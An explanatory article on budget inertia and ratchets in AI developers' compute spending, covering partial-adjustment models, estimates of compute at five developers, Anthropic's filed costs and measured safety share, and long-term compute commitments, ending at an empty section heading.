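# Budget inertia and ratchets in compute and safety spending at AI developers

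## What are budget inertia and a budget ratchet at an AI developer?

AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train large AI models and sell access to them. Each has a limited supply of chips to divide among several uses, including making models more capable and keeping them from doing harm. Budget inertia is the slow movement of a budget from its past level to the level decision-makers would now choose. For example, if managers become more worried about harm and can redivide the chips at will, they can change the budget within weeks. If last year's division constrains this year's, the change may take years. A budget ratchet is a lopsided kind of inertia, in which a budget rises more easily than it falls.

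### What a developer divides

A developer budgets money, chip time and staff. Money buys the other two, but they need not change in proportion to spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, warn that spending on compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs models) differs from the amount of calculation the chips perform. Chips sit idle between experiments or while researchers debug a failed job, whereas a final training run keeps them busy. A dollar moved from a final training run to experiments therefore tends to buy less calculation.

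Adding people to a team takes longer than adding chips. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, based on the registration document (S-1) the company filed before selling shares to the public. A manager can double the chips of a fifty-person safety team overnight, but hiring another fifty people takes much longer, and until they arrive the team may have no use for some of the new chips. Observers can then mistake slow hiring for slow reallocation of compute.

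How many uses compute has depends on who is counting. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts capability research, safety research and customers. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, also counts three in the interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, but they are model development, internal use and serving customers. Safety has no heading of its own in Rao's list, and internal use has none in Gan's. Together they give four:

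- Capability research, meaning the training of stronger models and the experiments behind them. Denain and Wu include small test runs, the generation of synthetic data (training material that models write) and models that the company never releases.
- Safety work, meaning research, testing, monitoring and security that aim to reduce harm.
- Serving customers. This is inference, the running of a finished model to answer questions or write code.
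- Internal inference, where the company's own staff run the models. Rao says that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars from the compute it sets aside for this.

These categories are hard to separate. Rao describes reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns a score, as basically inference with a reward attached, so much capability research may look like serving to anyone monitoring the chips. Safety and capability are even harder to separate, because the split depends on a counting rule. When Anthropic published a safety share of its research compute in September 2026, it classified work that advanced both equally as capability, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Counting that work as safety would raise the share without any change in how the chips were used.

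An AI developer may not have a safety budget in the ordinary sense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute among them. Gan quotes the company as planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". What an outsider would call the safety budget could be the sum of many separate decisions, with no single budget line that anyone defends from year to year. That would leave less room for inertia and make it harder to observe.

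### An amount, a share, and a share of the increase

In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months and safety work always gets 5% of it. After six months, safety work has twice as much compute as at the start, but its share is the same. The company can truthfully report whichever of these facts sounds better.

For example, a developer might have 100 units of compute, with 5 allocated to safety, and then double its total to 200. If safety keeps its 5 units, its share halves to 2.5% without any cut to its compute. If it keeps its 5% share, it has 10 units. If it receives 20% of the increase, it has 25 units, or 12.5% of the new total. If managers want safety to have 20% of the total immediately, without taking compute from other teams, they have to give it 35 of the 100 new units.

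Promises come in all three forms, and one form can sometimes look like another. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured to date. This looks like a share but is an amount, because it excludes chips the company bought later.

Gan writes the shares of capability research, safety research and customers as three numbers that sum to one, so any share that safety gains must come from customers or capability research (or from internal inference, if it is counted as a fourth use). In a fixed pool of compute, losing share means losing chips, but in a growing pool it need not. If capability research goes from 60 units out of 100 to 80 out of 200, its share drops from 60% to 40%, but it has a third more compute than before. A developer that finds it almost impossible to take chips away from a team can therefore still change its priorities a great deal, provided its pool keeps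 growing.

### The partial-adjustment formula

Economists have an old and simple way to write inertia down. Dorgn (1985) traces the partial-adjustment model to work by Nerlove in 1958. In the notation of budgets it reads:

b(t) = λb(t−1) + (1−λ)b*

Here b(t) is this period's budget, b(t−1) is last period's, and b* is the budget that decision-makers now want. The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the gap between b(t−1) and b* that remains this period. At λ = 0 the budget moves all the way to b*, and at λ = 1 it never changes. Some textbooks define λ the other way round. In the University of Bath's lecture notes, *Partial Adjustment Model*, λ is the speed of adjustment, so a high λ means little inertia.

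Suppose a developer spends 5% of its compute on safety, its managers now want 20%, and λ = 0.8. The share rises to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8% after one period, 10.4% after two, and 12.3% after three. The gap to the target shrinks by a fifth each period, from 15 percentage points to 12, 9.6, and then 7.7, so closing half of it takes a little over three periods.

Whether that is slow depends on the length of a period. About 41% of the gap remains after a year if λ = 0.8 per quarter, and 80% remains if λ = 0.8 per year. A company can also have a different λ for each decision. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys compute capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes the total slow to change. But the notes to the podcast episode, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), mention daily meetings to allocate compute, and Rao says the company can adjust how it divides that compute "on a relatively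 short time horizon". This is an executive's description of his own company, without figures, but it is a reason not to infer slow reallocation from slow purchasing.

Growth puts a limit on how much inertia old budgets can cause. Imagine managers who never take compute from any team but hand out all new compute in the proportions they now want. If total compute grows by a fraction g each period, the safety share becomes

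s(t) = [s(t−1) + g·s*] / (1+g)

where s is the safety share and s* is the share the managers want. This is the partial-adjustment formula again, with λ = 1/(1+g). Growth of 25% per period gives λ = 0.8, exactly the example above. A doubling gives 0.5, and a fourfold rise gives 0.25. By Gan's account Anthropic's spending on compute rose about fourfold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace a developer could leave every existing allocation untouched and still go from 5% to just over 16% in a year, if it wanted 20% and the new chips were free to assign. So when a company growing this fast keeps a low safety share for several years, a reluctance to cut anyone's budget cannot be the whole explanation. Either something ties up the new compute as well, or the managers do not want a higher share.

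Inertia can be sensible. Kennan (1979), in *The Estimation of Partial Adjustment Models with Rational Expectations*, notes that economists have used the model in many areas to describe the best behaviour when adjustment is costly. Moving chips away from a team may waste a half-finished experiment or leave specialists with nothing to run. If so, a sensible manager moves some chips now and more later, and b* is the budget the manager would pick if adjustment had no cost.

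The formula is also crude, and Dorgn recommends diagnostic checks to detect when a model this simple does not fit. These checks are useful for AI budgets because a developer may hold an allocation constant for months and then change it all at once when a new data centre opens. An estimate of λ based on only a few such dates could take almost any value.

### When rises and cuts differ

In a ratchet, λ is higher for cuts than for rises. Let it be 0.2 on the way up and 0.8 on the way down, and let the desired budget go from 100 to 200 and then back to 100. The budget climbs to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180. When managers want 100 again, it falls only to 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 100 = 164. Without the asymmetry the result looks quite different:

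| λ for rises | λ for cuts | Budget at start | One period after the wish rises to 200 | One period after the wish returns to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 180 | 116 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 120 | 116 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 180 | 164 |

A company that adjusts its budget quickly and one that adjusts it slowly both end at 116. Only the company that raises its budget more readily than it cuts it keeps most of an increase that is no longer wanted.

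The ratchet's effect builds up if managers' desired budget keeps changing. Suppose it alternates between 100 and 200 for a long time. With equal λ in both directions, the actual budget averages 150, the same as the desired budget. With the ratchet, it eventually swings between about 176 and 195, averaging roughly 186. This is about a quarter above what managers want on average, purely because they kept changing their minds. One plausible cause of such a ratchet in AI is the take-or-pay contract, under which a developer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

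A ratchet matters for safety mainly when it applies to the capability research budget. If that budget grows in good times and barely shrinks afterwards, a safety team that wants more of a fixed pool has to get it from compute meant for customers or internal use.

### Two look-alikes

A budget that has only ever gone up is weak evidence of a ratchet, because budgets also rise every year when the returns to spending stay high. Rao says Anthropic "will not go below" a certain level of compute for model development, even when this makes customers harder to serve, because it expects very high returns from having the best models. If his account is right, the managers still want the money where it is and b* has not fallen, even though the floor looks a lot like a ratchet from outside.

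An observer can distinguish a ratchet from growth explained by returns only when b* falls, for example because revenue drops or a line of research stops producing useful results. The observer can then compare how fast the budget falls with how fast it rose after good news of similar size. If returns explain the growth, the budget falls as quickly as it rose. Under a ratchet, spending stays high after the reason for it has gone, and people inside the company could say that they would not approve it if it were proposed now.

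A constant share can also arise without inertia, if managers still prefer it. A safety share of 5% in three successive years fits λ = 1 with managers who want 20%, and it also fits λ = 0 with managers who want 5%. Loosening the budget process would help in the first case and do nothing in the second. The two cases differ in how quickly spending adjusts after managers change their minds, for instance because of a new chief executive or an accident. The budget moves to the new share almost at once if managers had simply preferred the old one, but slowly if inertia had kept it there.

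The division of new compute is a second clue, and it can be observed without a dramatic event. If safety gets 20% of newly arrived, unassigned chips but has only 5% of compute overall, managers evidently want it to have more than 5%, and old allocations are keeping its overall share low. If safety gets 5% of the new chips, managers probably want 5%, though they may be applying an old percentage out of habit.

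All of these tests require an estimate of b*, which nobody outside the company can see. Kennan notes that data on expectations are usually unavailable, so economists have relied on proxies. For an AI developer, the obvious proxy is what its leaders say they want, but leaders have reasons to overstate how much they want to spend on safety. If a company announces 20%, privately wants 6% and spends 5%, an outsider would see what looks like severe inertia.

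The safety share that Anthropic published covers a single sample week in July 2026, so it estimates b at only one moment. Estimating λ requires at least two measurements of b, with a known change in b* between them. Repeating the measurement could come closer to a real test. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing the frontier. Such an agreement would have a date, and the number of months the compute split took to follow it would be a fair measure of inertia.

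### Where inertia might come from

Three mechanisms are usually suspected of causing budget inertia. Baselines hold a budget in place when managers start from last period's figure and argue only about the change. Fixed shares do so when a company keeps to a promised or customary percentage after the reasons for it have changed. Internal bidding, in which teams compete for a limited pool of chips, probably does so because a team that already has plenty of compute has more results to show when it requests its next allocation.

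## How much do AI developers spend on capability, customers and safety?

Outsiders know roughly how much compute the largest AI developers have. They know less about how the developers divide it between research and customers, and their only figures for safety cover one company for one week. The evidence also varies in quality. Anthropic filed some of the numbers below with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where false statements carry legal penalties. Journalists obtained others from unnamed sources or leaked documents, and analysts based estimates on both.

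### Compute at five developers

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, published *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025. The totals combine research, training and inference. They are measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same processing power.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
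|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI probably had the most compute, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that the order could easily be the reverse. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips, and Epoch has to estimate how many go to the AI division rather than to advertising systems or outside cloud customers.

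The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. A hundred megawatts will run about 69,000 H100s, at roughly 1,450 watts each including the surrounding equipment. The same power will run about 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, but each of those does the work of 2.5 H100s, so together they equal about 121,000 H100s.

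By this method, OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold rise in two years, using 9.5 times the power.

Epoch checked the result with a second method, converting OpenAI's reported cloud spending ($6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025) into chips at the rental prices of the time. The two methods give similar figures for the end of 2025 (1.64 million and 1.74 million chips) but differ more for the end of 2024 (506,000 and 384,000). OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 3.2-fold during 2025 by one method and 4.5-fold by the other.

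Even at the lower figure, protecting old allocations could cause only limited inertia by itself. With a 3.2-fold rise, leaving the old chips where they were and allocating only the new ones in the desired proportions would have closed over two-thirds of the gap within the year. Growth this fast may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI at only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could still outgrow world supply by taking a larger share. Once the top developers use most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

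The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. Its main input is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a company has reasons to play down a rival. Epoch allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also cites an Amazon data-centre campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, which alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. For the end of 2024, Epoch relies solely on reported spending and estimates 209,000 H100-equivalents for the whole company. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025.

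Comparisons of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on whether they count the chips that run each company's models on other companies' cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models this way. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its Claude models on these services, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft before 2026. Epoch follows each company's own accounting, so it counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. It thinks this choice could change the estimates by 10 to 25%.

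### OpenAI's split between research and inference

Epoch concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that research had a larger share in 2024. It gives no exact share for 2024, but its other numbers imply roughly three-quarters, since Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research compute that year at about $5 billion and the company's reported cloud spending was $6.8 billion.

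Half of the $16.3 billion reported for 2025 is about $8.2 billion, so research compute grew by roughly $3 billion while its share fell from about 74% to 50%. Inference grew from under $2 billion to about $8 billion, which is two-thirds of the whole increase. "About evenly" is imprecise, but inference gained more than research whether research had 45% or 55% of the 2025 total. Research received a quarter of the increase in the first case and a little over 40% in the second.

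OpenAI seems to have changed its shares this much without cutting anyone's budget. Its customer base grew, and most of the new compute went to serving customers. This is evidence against a fixed research share, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's research budget has a ratchet, because OpenAI had no need to cut research spending in these two years.

### What research compute pays for

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch, estimate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

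The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research compute because they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over four quarters, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. They did not disclose the cost of individual models, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of calculations each model's training required, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu also assumed that a company pays for a model about one quarter before releasing it.

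MiniMax's higher percentage is largely due to its video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Estimates of the cost of training Hailuo 02 range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, near the other two. The 12.2% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could exclude the cost of training the Hailuo models but not the cost of the research behind them.

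So at all three companies, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final runs. This matters for budget inertia because a large training run is expensive to interrupt, while a manager can let a batch of experiments finish and then give the chips to another team. If the pattern also holds at the other large developers, unfinished training runs tie up only a small part of research compute, and any inertia in the rest has another cause.

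### Anthropic's spending on compute

Among the large independent developers, only Anthropic has accounts that are public in a filing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October 2026, includes results for the first half of the year. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors. The accounts showed costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion.

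Anthropic's filing gives its total spending on compute and infrastructure and the cost of serving paying customers, but no separate total for research. Tom's Hardware estimated research spending by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers, and an allowance for free Claude users, from the total. The last two columns in this table are calculated from the figures before them.

| Use of compute | Status | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase | Share of increase |
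|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | Filed | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | $6.62bn | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | Filed | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | $1.36bn | 21% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | Press estimate | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | $0.52bn | 8% |
| Research, training and internal use, at least | Press estimate | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | $4.73bn | 71% |

The filed figures alone show that about a fifth of the extra money went to serving paying customers. The share of compute spending that went to serving them fell from 44% to 27%. Both percentages are upper limits, because the cost of serving customers can include items other than compute.

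Anthropic could have sold more compute to customers but chose to put most of its new capacity into research, training and internal use. Its revenue rose 14-fold between the two half-years, and it told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. This choice fits the account of Krishna Rao, its finance chief, who describes a minimum level of compute for model development. It fits a budget with fixed shares less well, because the share for research, training and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds in a year.

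That two-thirds also includes safety work and internal inference, so the share spent on capability research is unknown. Internal inference has probably grown a lot. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The mixture also makes it risky to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, whose research share moved in the opposite direction. The OpenAI figures cover earlier years, come from press reports and may treat internal use differently.

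The filing offers a rare check on press figures. Epoch relied on a report in The Information that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The draft prospectus gives $7.3 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. If both numbers cover the same costs, the report was about 7% too low. An error of that size would not undermine the rough calculation for OpenAI above, but leaks about OpenAI may not be equally accurate.

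The third quarter may have differed from the first half. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports $18.8 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the nine months to September, out of $34.5 billion of operating expenses. Subtracting the first half's costs leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the first two quarters combined.

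About $5 billion of this went on short-term compute, which costs considerably more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic buys such compute when demand exceeds its existing capacity. A larger share of the increase may therefore have gone to serving customers in the summer than in the spring. Because short-term compute is more expensive, the number of chips also grew by less than spending did. These sums exclude the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay in future years.

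### Anthropic's safety share

The accounts have no line for safety. The only measured safety share comes from Anthropic's post of 17 September 2026 about the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during the week of 13–20 July went to safety work. The safety share was about 12% within AI-driven research, the part that AI carries out itself.

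EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. Soni, reporting for Reuters, agrees with Mint that it is the share of AI-driven work's compute that went to safety, which is probably correct. If so, AI-driven work used at most half of all research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6% reported for safety overall. If it used a quarter, safety work used about 4% of the remaining three-quarters.

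Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work that served capability and safety equally as capability work. If such work took 10% of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety total from 6% to 11%.

Some press reports confused the safety share with the compute overhead of monitoring. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the percentages are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Safety work is also much broader than monitoring, which Anthropic measured separately. Its automated monitor checks every action by the AI agents on its main internal platform before the action takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. The overhead of monitoring would be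 the compute that such a system uses, relative to the compute used by the agents it checks. A developer could have a high monitoring overhead and do hardly any safety research.

Safety makes up a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute spending. Six per cent of the $5.93 billion in the table is about $360 million, or 4% of the total for the first half of 2026. This is only an illustration, because the sample week fell just after the half-year ended and the $5.93 billion includes internal use that Anthropic may not class as research. It also leaves out any safety work that the company books under serving customers, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

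Anthropic says it will publish these measurements regularly. EconoTimes was still reporting the July week on 25 October, so there may be no second set yet. A single week could be unrepresentative, for instance if a large capability experiment was running or a safety team was testing a model before release.

### Counting safety staff

Staff numbers cover more companies, but they are less reliable. For a March 2026 column, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked several developers how many people they employed on safety, but they declined to say. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the safety share was at most 3.4%.

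Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined safety broadly, to include securing AI systems and protecting users' mental health as well as research on making models follow human values. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people would not appear in a company's own headcount, but the search could also easily miss employees who say little about their work online.

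OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the count of their safety staff was too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. The claim is plausible, because an engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team. It is also hard to check, and a company that spreads safety across every team can claim almost any number of safety staff. xAI did not reply.

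The 119 people's share of Anthropic's staff is uncertain because the company was growing quickly. Financial Express reports that its headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies fewer than 2,000 employees at the start of that period and about 5,300 at the end. The headcount in March 2026 was presumably in between, which puts the safety share between about 2% and 6%.

### Why the shares do not compare

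Anthropic's safety teams have 6% of its research compute and 2 to 6% of its staff, but these shares are a poor guide to whether safety researchers have more chips than their colleagues. They seem to imply that safety researchers have between one and about three times the average. However, the compute figure covers only research, while the headcount includes salespeople and lawyers, who use few chips. Safety staff also vary in their needs, from someone investigating misuse, who may need only a laptop, to someone training experimental models, who may need thousands of chips.

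Spending is also an imprecise measure of how many chips a developer or team uses. By the reported figures, Anthropic spent 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did, but by Epoch's estimates it had 68% as many H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would raise the year-end figure more than the annual bill. Anthropic may also pay less per chip, because it uses many Amazon and Google chips in place of Nvidia's. Similarly, if a company's safety team ran its experiments on older, cheaper chips, its share of spending would be lower than its share of chip-hours.

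Safety spending has no agreed definition. Anthropic sorted compute by the purpose of the work, while Glass.ai sorted people by what they appear to do. Neither method counts the cost of delaying or withholding a model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay can cost a company far more than a year of safety experiments, but it adds nothing to the safety share of compute or staff, so a developer that releases every model immediately could report the same 6%.

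Most developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, do not appear to have published a measured figure for the share of their compute that goes to safety, though OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity. Google and Meta can also include their AI divisions' compute in the accounts of their much larger businesses without reporting it separately.

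## Why is compute spending easier to raise than to cut?

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to pay $900.9 billion in future years, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 48 times what it spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. A developer can raise its commitments by signing another contract, but it usually can't cut them without waiting for contracts to end, finding someone else to use the chips, or persuading a supplier to accept less.

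### From forecast to bill

Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows what customers will buy. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the risks both ways at a conference in December 2025. If the company orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bill. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning growth it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

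So far, Anthropic has erred by planning for too little compute rather than too much. In its prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic IPO*, the company admits to having "significantly underestimated our compute requirements". Managers who have run short several times probably order more the next time.

Developers then turn the forecast into long contracts. Mint reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon lasts ten years, whereas cloud contracts typically last five years or less. One data-centre lease that begins in 2027 has a 20-year term.

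Signing a compute contract adds little to the current year's costs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic books the expense "as compute becomes available to us". A contract signed in 2026 may therefore not appear in its accounts until 2027 or 2028. The minimum payments to Microsoft began in November 2026, and Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to deliver its full capacity in December. More chips from Broadcom and the first from AMD follow in 2027.

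Under a take-or-pay contract, much of the bill no longer depends on use once the capacity arrives. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a "true-up" clause in the Amazon agreement that requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the promised $110 billion by April 2036. If the minimum applies only to the decade as a whole, without yearly instalments, Anthropic could still make up for a slow year in later years.

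Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can cut their spending at any time. Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment* puts the backlog, the revenue customers have contracted for, at $13.8 billion in September. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over the following 12 months.

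Raising compute spending can be much quicker than cutting it. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought its $5 billion of short-term compute and had the chips before the quarter ended. A company with $5 billion too much take-or-pay capacity has no equally quick way to get rid of it. In the partial-adjustment formula, an increase closes most of the gap to the desired budget within one period, while a cut closes almost none of it until the contracts run out.

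### Why leaving chips idle saves so little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs a developer $3.00 an hour. The developer owes $2.60 of this whether or not the chip runs. The other $0.40 covers electricity and other costs that it avoids by switching the chip off. Customers no longer need the chip, but a research team has an experiment for it worth $1.00 an hour, and another company would rent it for $2.00 an hour.

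| Dollars per chip-hour | Leave it idle | Run the experiment | Rent it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed payment | −2.60 | −2.60 | −2.60 |
| Avoidable running cost | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Value or rent received | 0 | +1.00 | +2.00 |
| Result | −2.60 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

Before signing a contract for chips at $3.00 an hour, a sensible manager would not pay for an hour to run an experiment worth $1.00. After signing, the same experiment is worth running if its value exceeds $0.40, the amount saved by switching the chip off for that hour. Switching off 10,000 such chips for a 30-day month would save $2.9 million of a $21.6 million bill.

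Some contracts further reduce how valuable an experiment must be to justify running it. Under a true-up clause, a developer on track to use less than its contracted minimum pays nothing extra for another hour of compute, so any experiment with some value is worth running. The company can therefore seem to outsiders unwilling to give up compute, even though its managers regret ordering it.

The last column matters because the experiment is a good use of the chip only if nobody would rent the chip for more than the experiment is worth. A manager will run the experiment if they compare it with leaving the chip idle, but not if they compare it with the rent the chip could earn. So the size of the ratchet depends a good deal on whether there is a market for unwanted capacity.

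### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to over $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September and reported at least $518 billion with six partners, in a story CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic left its own total blank in the public prospectus of 26 October, so journalists added up the contracts it named. The New York Times, MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware all reached a total of up to $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware lists the parts. The table compares these with the figures from Reuters, in billions of dollars.

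| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | Can Anthropic leave if the supplier performs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | No |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | No |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | No |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | No |
| SpaceXAI, at most | 84.5 | 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | 20 | 20 | No, but the amount is not fixed |
| Nscale, at most | not counted | 44.6 | No, but it pays only for delivered capacity |
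| Lambda | not counted | 41.3 | Not once Lambda has secured its site |
| Google chips for 2028–2031 | not counted | 125–150 | Not stated |
| Total | 518 | 782–807 | |

The gap between $518 billion and $807 billion is $289 billion. About $150 billion of it is the top estimate for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028. Another $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller suppliers outside the Reuters count. The remaining $53 billion comes from larger amounts for SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the $807 billion as a fixed liability, because the total mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

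Reuters also reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or due regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts in the table add up to $414 billion, which accounts for that 80%.

Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, in an amendment on 2 November, a week after the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that this total leaves out AMD and the later Google chips because those deals have no fixed dollar amount. It is still higher than the press totals. The other contracts in the table come to about $637 billion, so the remaining $260 billion or so must be for deals that journalists had not counted, presumably including long data-centre leases.

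UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying Fortune, adds the later Google chips to $417 billion of agreements that it dates to the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, because Tom's Hardware gives minimum purchase commitments of only about $55 billion at that point, excluding leases, and $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026.

The official total is not entirely firm either. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and permits. This leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, without those rights or conditions. The share is close to the 80% in the September draft, although the total has since grown by almost three-quarters.

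About half of the $900.9 billion falls due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion. The contracts are based on the assumption that it will grow a lot more.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has filed for a share offering only confidentially, so outsiders cannot check its contracts in the same way. Its best-known plan, the $500 billion Stargate project, is not comparable with Anthropic's total because OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

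Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in November 2025 of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second total is less than half the first, but it covers only about five years, so the yearly average fell by about a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. Even that may overstate the change, since a growing company would spend most of an eight-year total in the last few years. If OpenAI did scale back, it most likely dropped plans it had not yet signed contracts for, which is much easier than leaving a contract.

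### Sticky costs

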